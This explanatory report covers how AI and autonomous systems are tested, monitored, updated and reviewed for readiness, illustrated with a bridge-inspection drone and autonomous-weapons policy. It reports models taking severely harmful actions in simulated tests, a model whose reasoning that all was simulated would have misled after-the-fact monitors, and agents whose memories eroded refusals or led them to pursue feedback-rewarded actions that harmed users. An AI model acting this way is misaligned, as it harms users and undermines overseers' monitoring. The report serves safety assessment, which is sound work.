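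Anthropic ran its own simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with a task that had no solution within the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. AISI had measured far lower rates for the latter two models, 1% and 0.3%. The tests differ in design and in what they count, so both could be right, but a safety case should not use any of these percentages as the expected rate in use. The ranking is more consistent, since Mythos 5 did worst in both tests.

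### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which a model works as a coding assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The four models they tested couldn't reliably tell these scenarios from real deployment, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. This is better evidence than a clean result on a test that models can easily recognise. But after similar tests of two later models, UK AISI said it couldn't rule out that awareness of being evaluated had changed their behaviour, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

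Adding realistic detail may not be enough to stop a model from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. A simulated company with a thousand convincing emails won't help much if nobody would give the model that task in practice.

Tests on real systems are the most realistic, but the July incident shows that they can put outsiders at risk. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Cutting the connection protects outsiders, but testers then have to simulate whatever the model would have found online, which gives it more chances to notice that it is being tested. For dangerous abilities, that trade-off seems clearly right. A realistic simulation can still show that a model is capable of a behaviour, and under what pressures, which is often enough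 to justify a safeguard.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a past conversation between a user and an older model, remove the older model's last reply and have the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, argues that simulating deployment in this way predicts how often misbehaviour will occur better than traditional tests do, partly because those tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model. It keeps traditional tests for stress-testing and rare risks.

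That division of labour makes sense. Replay roughly reproduces the mix of ordinary requests, which an estimate of frequency needs. But a sample of past conversations will contain few rare disasters, because, like any test, it is limited in size, and it will contain none of the uses people invent after the new model comes out. Replay is also harder to use with agents, because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, the record no longer shows what would have happened next and testers have to simulate it.

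The old model's style can also reveal that a conversation is a test. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it. Replacing up to nine of the most recent messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which is easier for a company with an established product than for an outside tester.

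### Staged release and monitoring

A system's behaviour in use can be observed directly only once people are using it, so a developer can release it to a few users first, watch it closely and widen access if the results are good. The highways authority might let the drone work on ten quiet bridges over one winter. This would give the authority a failure rate measured with ordinary operators and real salt stains, but the rate would apply only to quiet bridges. The trial could also cause real harm, so this approach suits failures that are limited and reversible much better than catastrophic ones.

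It also depends on noticing the failures. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But its new monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, a sign that did not depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

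Reviewing records afterwards can be slow as well. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 records and found three incidents, but it missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while collecting material for an outside investigator. They contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

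## What changes when a system learns or is updated after testing?

Test results describe the version of a system that was tested. Companies keep changing AI systems after release, and some systems change themselves, so a reviewer has to work out how much of the old evidence applies to the version now in use.

A system can learn while it operates, or its maker can retrain it from time to time. A supplier can alter a model that a product relies on without changing the model's name. An AI agent can also change while its model stays the same, because it saves notes on past work or gains new tools. Suppose the bridge drone has passed its tests, and a language model from an outside supplier writes the drone's reports.

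| What happens | Evidence that still holds | Evidence that needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| The flight software learns from every flight | Tests of parts that can't learn, such as the motors | Success rates, which describe the drone on the day of the test |
| The company retrains the crack detector every six months | Flight tests that don't depend on the detector | Crack detection results |
| The supplier changes the report-writing model behind the same name | Tests of flight and crack detection | Report tests, from a date the company doesn't know |
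| The report-writing agent saves notes or installs tools | Tests of the model with an empty memory | Tests of the agent as a whole |

After an update, the existing evidence for an unchanged part of the system remains valid only if the update can't affect that part. For example, a retrained crack detector that needs more computing time could slow down an obstacle detector on the same processor.

### Learning during operation

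The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers may barely notice the change. They would have to judge whether the lesson was sensible, and then find out how it affects missions over other brown ground. A vehicle that crossed ploughed fields in its tests might now take a long detour around them. The Department therefore says that tests of such a system give only a snapshot of its performance and trustworthiness.

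Testers can also examine how the system learns by staging mishaps and checking what it does afterwards. But its behaviour now depends on its history, and there are far more possible histories than combinations of conditions. The highways authority's 36 combinations make 46,656 possible sequences of three flights.

The Department warns that a learning system may drift, meaning its performance in some conditions gradually moves away from what its users need. It also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which later learning replaces nearly all of the system's original training. The danger is greatest when everyday use leaves out rare but important situations.

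A running average shows how this can happen. Suppose the drone updates its estimate of stopping distance after each flight, giving the new flight a weight of 1% and the previous estimate a weight of 99%. After 300 dry summer flights, its original training, including the wet flights, counts for only about 5% of the estimate. Neural networks forget less evenly, but the cause is similar. New examples keep adjusting the same settings that stored the old lessons.

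If every drone in a fleet of 50 learns separately, the fleet soon becomes 50 different systems. The authority could then no longer pool the drones' injury-free flights to calculate an upper limit on the injury rate.

The Department still sees a case for learning in the field, since a system that adapts could have an advantage over an enemy that keeps changing tactics. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists ways to restrain the learning, such as having the system request help or limiting what it may try. A company can also collect data from a drone in flight, retrain its software on the ground and release it as an ordinary update. The drone then adapts more slowly, but testers can examine a fixed version before it flies.

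### How much an update changes

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happened when OpenAI's customers moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they randomly shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the same procedure found no false changes.

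| Upgrade and subject | Average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

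Every upgrade, including those that raised the average score, improved performance on some questions and worsened it on others. An old score is therefore a fair guide to the new model's average but a poor guide to how it will do on a particular task. The percentages probably overstate how much performance changes in everyday work, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models often succeeded only some of the time.

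Almost all of the 3.9-point fall in the instruction-following score came from formatting. With marking that ignored surface differences in format, the score fell by only 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice such a change, but a program that requires an exact format could reject them.

These were named upgrades, so customers knew when to test again. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that providers hadn't announced. They checked 189 endpoints (the addresses where customers' software sends requests) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. All but three involved open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

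The rate of suspected changes varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine on 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none on 19. The OpenAI endpoints gave 6.9 years of observation in total, so by the rule of three their true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes a year. No provider confirmed a change. Two of the providers the researchers contacted said they could not share details, and two did not reply. A suspected change may also come from new hardware or software around the model, and it isn't evidence that the model got worse.

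*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests from mid-August and early October and found large changes in the behaviour of two OpenAI models through the same interface. This is hard to reconcile with Chauvin and colleagues' finding, though the two teams may not have tested the same endpoints. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) offers weaker evidence from a small manual trial, in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests a silent change as a possible cause, but ordinary variation between attempts could explain a single failure.

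### Memory and tools

An agent can become less safe even if its model does not change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through three rounds of software repair and store the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code when its memory was empty, but only 54.4% after it had stored these strategies. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

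A test of the model alone would have missed this. However, the study compared an empty memory with a full one, so part of the drop may come from adding any long block of coding advice, whatever the agent had learned. It also tested only one model and one way of storing memories.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. If customers give good ratings after refunds, a service agent may start offering refunds nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with an invented history. In more than 60% of them, leading models chose the action that had earned good feedback, even though it harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behavior, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in normal use.

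Agents that wrote and reused their own tools also introduced possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and agents that looked for tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time. The study followed two models through 200 steps of self-training, in which a model sets itself tasks and learns from them. Their share of safe answers fell gradually, so a test at the start would have given little warning of the decline.

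Memory is easier to control than training because an operator can wipe it and return the agent to the state that the testers examined, though the agent then loses anything useful it had learned. A less drastic option is to test the agent with a particular set of memories and freeze them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests models both with and without accumulated memories, which at least measures the difference they make.

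### Agreeing changes in advance

A regulator can approve some future changes when it approves the original product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled device* (2024) describes the first final version of the FDA's guidance, issued in December 2024. The FDA issued another final version in August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan has three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

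Suppose a company makes software that finds tumours in chest scans. With its first application to the FDA, it submits a plan to retrain the software twice a year on scans from more hospitals. In the plan, the company commits to testing each new version on scans kept out of training, and to releasing it only if it finds at least 92% of tumours on every type of scanner. The company also assesses what could go wrong, such as worse results on older scanners. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can retrain, test and release without a new application. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The company would probably need one to use the software on children, which the plan doesn't cover.

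The pass mark in such a plan should refer to a fixed standard. If the plan only required each version to be at most one percentage point worse than the last, ten permitted updates could take the software from 95% to 85%.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Under Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification, and so needs no new conformity assessment, if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. The rules will cover systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That gives the owner of an older system a reason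 to put off a major improvement, even one that would make it safer.

For aircraft, the Act relies mainly on separate aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 the agency still had to respond to comments on the proposal. A manufacturer that wants its aircraft to learn in flight therefore has no finished AI rule to follow. A draft concept paper that EASA (2026) released in June adds reinforcement learning, but this doesn't permit learning in flight, because engineers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before take-off.

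These plans suit changes that a company can describe beforehand, but nobody could have written "avoid brown ground" into one before the vehicle encountered the branches.

### Testing again

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers repeat after every change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests choosing a set of situations, setting a minimum performance for each, and rejecting any update that falls below any of those minimums. This protects performance in common situations. An update can still make the system worse in a rare situation that the set leaves out, so the Club expects developers to argue, with evidence, that the update's benefit outweighs this risk.

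*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that works across language models for identifying the cases an update is most likely to break. Such a sign would reduce the work of retesting, because testers could rerun only those cases.

When a system's results vary, running each test once before and after an update isn't enough to tell whether the system has changed. Suppose an agent used to pass a test 90% of the time and now passes it 60% of the time. A single run of each version has only a 36% chance of showing a pass followed by a failure. If the agent's pass rate had stayed at 80%, the same pattern would still appear in 16% of comparisons. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results hadn't.

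Developers can sometimes carry old evidence forward by comparing the outputs of the two versions. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so:

$$p_{\text{new}}\;\le\;p_{\text{old}}+\delta$$

Here p is each version's failure rate and δ is the share of cases in which their outputs differ. Suppose the company runs both versions of its crack detector on 30,000 stored photographs and gets identical results. By the rule of three, δ is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so the new detector's failure rate exceeds the old one's by at most 1 in 10,000. Nobody has to mark the photographs by hand for this comparison. If the versions disagree on 2% of the photographs, engineers need to inspect only those 600. The photographs must represent real use. The method works less well for flight software, because a drone that steers differently then receives different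 sensor data.

To make installation safer, the Club suggests updating a vehicle only when it is parked with nobody inside, or running two copies so that one can work while the other is updated. If the update fails, the system can return to the last version known to work.

Returning to an older model is also a change that needs testing. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, performance got reliably worse on 6% of the mathematics questions and reliably better on 17%. Anyone who relied on GPT-5.5 and went back to GPT-5.4 would see performance get worse on that 17%. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same asymmetry in models that judge search results, and points out that falling prices give customers a reason to return to older models.

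Operators also need to learn how updates change the system's behavior. If an update makes the drone back away sideways from obstacles instead of climbing, it may be safer on average but less predictable to an operator who learned on the old version. The Club advises developers to consider all the changes since the operator's last training, because several small updates can together make the drone unfamiliar.

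### Monitoring and triggers for a new review

To run a regression suite at the right time, a customer needs to know when the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues' method detects changes cheaply. Every hour, a program sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It compares the averages from the latest 24 requests with those from the previous 24, and raises an alarm if the gap is far larger than usual. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large marketplace, supplied the probabilities. The method also doesn't show what changed, so it is useful mainly as a signal to run the full suite.

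Machines can monitor themselves in a similar way. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving a robot descriptions of how its parts should behave and of the limits under which a regulator certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the robot can stop relying on it and alert its operator. The robot checks whether its existing certificate still applies, without certifying itself again. This works better for a failing sensor than for a learned habit, because in the vehicle that avoids brown ground, every part may be working as described.

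Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, explains why approval can't be final. He describes a pyramid with certainty at the top and uncertainty at the bottom. Regulators approve a system when it rises above a threshold of acceptable risk, but an accident, a new setting or a connection to another system can move it back down. For example, infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's blood, were involved in 56,000 recorded incidents in the United States from 2005 to 2009, and the FDA responded by suggesting software validation and explicit safety cases. Smith expects autonomous systems to need such corrections closer to real time, and calls the result an "equilibrium of adaptability".

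The pyramid has no scale, so a regulator has to set a numerical threshold for when a system has declined too far. Suppose the regulator reviews the drone again if 11 or more of any 100 flights fail. At the 5% failure rate from the trials, this would happen by chance about 1% of the time. If the failure rate had doubled, 100 flights would trigger a review only 42% of the time, and if it had tripled, about 90%. Some events, such as an injury, should trigger a review the first time they happen.

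### Limiting what a changed system can do

Runtime assurance depends less on knowing what the system has learned. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" that can take control from the autonomous software and works with any algorithm that fits its interface. Evidence about the monitor and the fallback can therefore remain valid after an update to the autonomous software, as long as neither changes.

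In the drone, a monitor might measure the distance to the pier and the closing speed many times a second. Its switching rule compares the distance with the space the drone needs to stop. If there is only just enough, a simple circuit takes over, brakes and backs away. The latest safe moment to switch comes at this distance:

$$d_{\text{switch}}=d_{\text{limit}}+e+v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here the limit is 2 metres, e is the largest error in the distance measurement, v is the closing speed, τ is the delay before braking starts and a is the braking deceleration. With an error of 0.2 metres, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the results are:

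| Closing speed | Latest safe switch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 2.4 metres from the pier |
| 1 metre per second | 2.75 metres |
| 2 metres per second | 3.8 metres |
| 3 metres per second | 5.35 metres |

If a gust halves the braking force, a drone that switches to its fallback at 3.8 metres while closing at 2 metres per second could end up only 1 metre from the pier. The engineers therefore have to set the switching distance using the worst braking they expect in the operating domain. This caution causes more interruptions, though, and an update that makes the controller fly closer to the limit could trigger the fallback on many flights.

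The fallback has to lead to a safe state. Landing early can be dangerous, and two of the drone's trial flights landed early on the carriageway. Over traffic, backing away and hovering would be better, but only while the battery lasts.

The monitor also needs a limit on something it can measure, such as distance. No simple sensor can measure whether the crack detector has missed a crack. The Department says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

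Finally, the monitor must not fail together with the controller. Suppose the controller steers towards a pier on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such error in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the drone hits a pier on one flight in a million. But if a tenth of the controller's errors come from a dirty camera that the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those, the drone hits a pier on about one flight in 10,000. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a design with an AI channel, a slow but always safe channel of conventional software, and a switch between them. The club is more doubtful about letting several learned models vote, because models that share training data may make the same mistakes.

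Aircraft meet these conditions fairly well. A flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres within which an aircraft can fly safely. Instruments measure these quantities directly, engineers can use physics to predict how much room a recovery needs, and a simple controller can level the wings and climb. But an aircraft can't fly level for ever, so the fallback has to hand over to something that can land it.

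### Leaving the operating domain

A drone that stays within its distance limit can still fly into weather it isn't approved for. In the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to show that a system stays safe both inside and outside its operating domain. Version 1.1 of the guidance came out in July 2026.

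Developers first decide how the system will recognise the boundary. It may have to use a substitute measurement. For example, a car can treat the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of too much rain. Because sensors are slow and imprecise, the system also needs a margin. In one of the guidance's examples, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h sets its own limit at 12 km/h. The system may also need to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum time, so that it doesn't keep switching in a variable wind. Developers then check what happens when the system approaches the boundary, crosses it and returns.

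Developers must also choose what the system does once it is outside its intended operating conditions. A submersible that has gone too deep can rise, but a car in a snowstorm can't change the weather and needs another way to reduce the risk. Handing control to a person is often too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. People who rarely take control also lose their skills, and they are most likely to have to take over in difficult conditions.

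The guidance covers only work done before deployment, so it doesn't address systems that change later. A 12 km/h margin that suited the original flight software may allow too much wind for a version that handles wind less well. A rain sensor can't detect that the drone has lost the ability to fly in rain. The developers would have to retest near the boundary after each update, or rely on the distance monitor to detect any resulting problems.

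### Limits for language agents

Some limits on a language agent are easy to measure, such as how much it can spend or which websites it can reach. Suppose a company caps each refund from its service agent at £50. An agent that has learned to please customers could still give away £49,000 in 1,000 refunds of £49, so the company also needs a daily cap on total refunds. These caps limit the loss, but they apply equally to justified and unjustified refunds.

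A safe state is also harder to define for an agent. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. An agent can also do all the harm in one step, by sending an email, whereas a drone approaches a pier gradually. The monitor must therefore check each irreversible action before it happens.

Checking whether an email is deceptive usually requires another language model. That model may have been trained on much the same text as the agent and may accept the same bad argument, as some of Anthropic's monitors would have done with Mythos 5. If an outside supplier hosts the monitoring model, the supplier can also change it without changing its name, and the company would then need to retest the monitor as well as the agent.

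## How do readiness reviews weigh predictability and test coverage?

By the bridge drone's final review, the highways authority may have a failure rate, a coverage figure, a forecast of which flights will go wrong and a monitor that backs the drone away from piers. The reviewers must make one decision from all of this, but many reviews start from a much older scale that doesn't record any of it.

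Technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked successfully in real operation. At level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the scale was meant mainly for hardware, and that an AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

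A level records the most realistic setting in which a system has worked, but not how many settings the testers tried or how often the system failed. The drone could reach level 7 with one good inspection of a working bridge on a dry afternoon. A drone that fails at random on one flight in five has an 80% chance of passing that demonstration, and a drone that fails only in the rain is certain to pass it. Once they passed, both would have the same level as a drone that hardly ever fails.

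This matters less for a battery or a steel bracket, because engineers can usually work out from physics how it will behave in similar conditions. Level 9 doesn't solve the problem either. If the company retrains the crack detector, the drone has years of service but the new detector has none, and it isn't obvious which one the level applies to. The levels are still useful for finding out whether a technology works outside a laboratory, but reviewers are wrong to treat a high level as evidence of safety.

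### Five criteria instead of one scale

Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose keeping the staged levels and adding five criteria. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each before full deployment.

| Criterion | What reviewers would check | Example for the bridge drone |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its users' goals and limits, even in new situations | It doesn't cross the playground to get a better photograph |
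| Justified confidence | Whether test evidence shows that it works within an acceptable risk, and how it fails | Failure rates at each wind level |
| Governance | Who is accountable, who controls versions and who monitors the system in use | A named engineer approves each update |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data represent real use | Photographs of wet and salt-stained concrete |
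| Human readiness | Whether operators know the system's limits and can step in | Operators have practised stopping the drone |

Browne and Bailey assess predictability under three criteria rather than as a criterion of its own. Most of it falls under justified confidence, which requires testers to understand how the system fails. Alignment also covers unexpected false outputs, and human readiness covers whether an operator can foresee a failure. For coverage, they assess the range of tests under justified confidence and the range of the data under data readiness.

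The overlap can be helpful. In one of the paper's examples, a vision system works in laboratory light but not at dusk. Reviewers could discover this from the training data, which are mostly daytime images, or from trials at dusk. Either way, the developers know to collect images at dusk, retrain the system and test it again.

When a review spreads predictability over several criteria, it can miss a problem that no single criterion covers. Suppose the company's tests show that the drone fails in gusts, so the reviewers are satisfied about justified confidence. Its operators have all passed a two-day course, so the reviewers are also satisfied about human readiness. If the course never mentioned gusts, the operators can't predict the drone's failures. The reviewers could check this directly by showing operators the conditions of 50 past flights and asking which flights failed.

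Browne and Bailey also call unexplained intelligence "inherently untrustworthy" and would mark some black-box systems as not fully ready. That seems too strong, since a wind gauge can make an opaque system's failures predictable. They allow for something like this by suggesting that operators be trained on a system's known failure cases when nobody can explain its inner workings.

The paper sets no pass mark for any of the five criteria. It says a system that made things up in 10% of trials would not be ready, but it leaves open whether a 5% error rate is tolerable, because that depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only makes recommendations. This is sensible, but reviewers must then set the pass marks themselves, which is the hardest part of their job.

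### The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons enter service. The directive also sets testing requirements and requires that people be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). When the Department revised the directive in 2023, it set up a working group to assemble the evidence. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior reviewers would still make the decision.

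Outsiders know little about how those reviewers weigh the evidence. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Department still discloses little about how it applies the directive.

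A US Senate bill gives more detail on what such reviews might examine. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced it on 8 June 2026 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026). A Senate committee then adopted much of it, in a form that would write the directive's existing reviews into law (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

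The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) requires a review before prototyping or formal development. At that stage there is little behaviour to examine, so the reviewers look at the design and the test plan. The weapon must be designed to finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend, and to stop or ask for more instructions if it can't. Like the Geneva draft, this requirement sets bounds without requiring anyone to forecast each move. The test plan must cover realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do.

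Before the weapon is fielded, reviewers must confirm that its developers have shown that commanders and operators can use it with appropriate judgement, and have built in the safety features. A monitoring regime must also be in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or how people use the weapon. The Under Secretary responsible for research and engineering would conduct both reviews, consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for the review before fielding.

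### Three years, new states and similar variants

Each verification under the bill would be valid for three years. If the drone company retrained its crack detector every six months, it would be on its sixth new version when the approval expired. The bill therefore relies on further tests and monitoring between reviews.

Under one rule, testing must identify any new operating state (a mode such as searching, tracking or returning home), and the Pentagon's operational test director can order extra tests of how the system behaves in it. The director can also require a new test of the whole system if the state transition matrix, a table showing which state can follow which, changes.

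Suppose the bridge drone gains a new mode in which it hovers beside the bridge until traffic has cleared. Testers would examine the hovering, and then how the drone enters and leaves that mode. A test of the hovering alone could miss, for example, that the drone can now go back to inspecting without checking its charge and might run short of battery.

The rule works less well for learned behaviour. A retrained detector can start to miss cracks in wet concrete while the drone remains in its ordinary "inspecting" state, so the table doesn't change. Another clause helps fill this gap by requiring tests of later changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse. But it applies at the director's discretion, so its value depends on how many tests the director orders and can afford.

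The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified. This avoids an unnecessary review when a missile has only been repainted, but it could be risky for a language model. Xu and Wu found that one upgrade made answers reliably worse on 15% of mathematics questions, yet a developer could reasonably call the two models similar because their average scores differed by only about four points.

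Some weapons would be exempt from all of this, including operator-supervised defences that fire at equipment, not people, to stop attacks that are time-critical or meant to overwhelm by numbers. The Secretary of Defense could also exempt a weapon that no person continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. A weapon with a high failure rate could therefore qualify if the alternatives were worse. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object to the exemption.

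The bill's future is uncertain. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, is part of the annual defence policy bill for 2027. A Senate vote to open debate failed on 14 July, and the full House of Representatives passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. According to Liang, the House committee's text gives the Pentagon more freedom and mainly requires it to update its directive. If Congress does not pass a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the Senate committee, which Reed is in line to chair, would start again.

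### Pressure for speed

The directive is also due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual reviews make sense when the technology changes so quickly. But in a letter on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Department would reduce them if it accelerated fielding or compressed testing.

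Responsibility for testing may also change. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate committee would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against adaptive enemies. The office could hardly do that job thoroughly after such a cut.

National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a joint task force is responsible for the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems under a Pentagon reorganisation that began in September 2026. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would also give a new robotics command its own operational test authority. People who use a weapon know the conditions it will face well, which should make their tests more realistic. But they may also be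 under orders to deploy it by a certain date, which is a good reason for someone else to decide whether it passed.

A memo of 28 September on defences against drones shows how a review can openly consider speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, which is fair. If a base expects two drone attacks a month and a new system would stop half of them, a three-month delay means three successful attacks that the system could have stopped. Reviewers can compare those attacks with the harm the system might do by shooting at the wrong aircraft.

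Under the same memo, approvers must use existing test results when another agency has already cleared the same configuration or use. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, they issue an interim or time-limited approval while others complete the paperwork. Reusing evidence saves money if the new site resembles the old one, but results from an empty desert provide little evidence about a base next to a busy airport.

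The armed services also cannot repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk, but finding out whether a change has done so sometimes requires a test. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which gives a reviewer with doubts a reason to approve.

### Certifying one task at a time

Reviewers can approve a system for some tasks without approving it for all of them. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this approach, called task-based certification. An autonomous system can earn certificates for particular tasks as it matures, much as a new pilot qualifies to fly alone by day before qualifying to fly at night.

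Testers break a mission into tasks and subtasks, build realistic scenarios for each, and choose measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety. They withhold the certificate for any task on which the system hasn't proved trustworthy enough. The bridge drone might be certified to inspect concrete bridges over rivers in dry daylight, and later steel ones. Certification for work over motorways could wait until the company had solved the problem of landings on the carriageway.

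This links approval to coverage, because a certificate applies only to tested tasks. It can also require many flights. To show with 95% confidence that the drone succeeds on at least 99% of flights, the company needs about 300 flights without a failure, so four separate tasks would need about 1,200. The company can reduce that number by sharing evidence about subtasks that are the same across tasks, such as take-off.

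Testing subtasks separately can also give a false sense of security. If a mission has five stages and each works 99% of the time, the whole mission works only about 95% of the time, assuming the stages fail independently. A drone may perform each stage well but handle the transitions between stages badly. Certifying a mission therefore requires first testing it as a whole.

The guidebook suggests basing pass marks on standards for trained people doing the same task, where those exist. If inspectors on ropes find 90% of cracks, the authority can reasonably require the drone to find at least the same share. This works less well for tasks that no person has done, or where experts have to judge quality by eye.

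The approaches differ most in who makes the decision:

| Procedure | Evidence on behaviour | Evidence on coverage | Who decides | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, as the Senate bill would codify it | Attacks stay within intended limits, and operators can intervene | Tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Senior Pentagon officials | None in the bill; the standard must suit the possible consequences |
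| Task-based certification | Measured performance on each task | Scenarios for each task, including unexpected events | Not specified, since the guidebook leaves out roles | Testers set measures for each task |
| Browne and Bailey's proposal | Test results, known ways of failing and limits on behaviour | A varied set of tests and representative data | Commanders and acquisition officials | None, but a minimum standard on each criterion |

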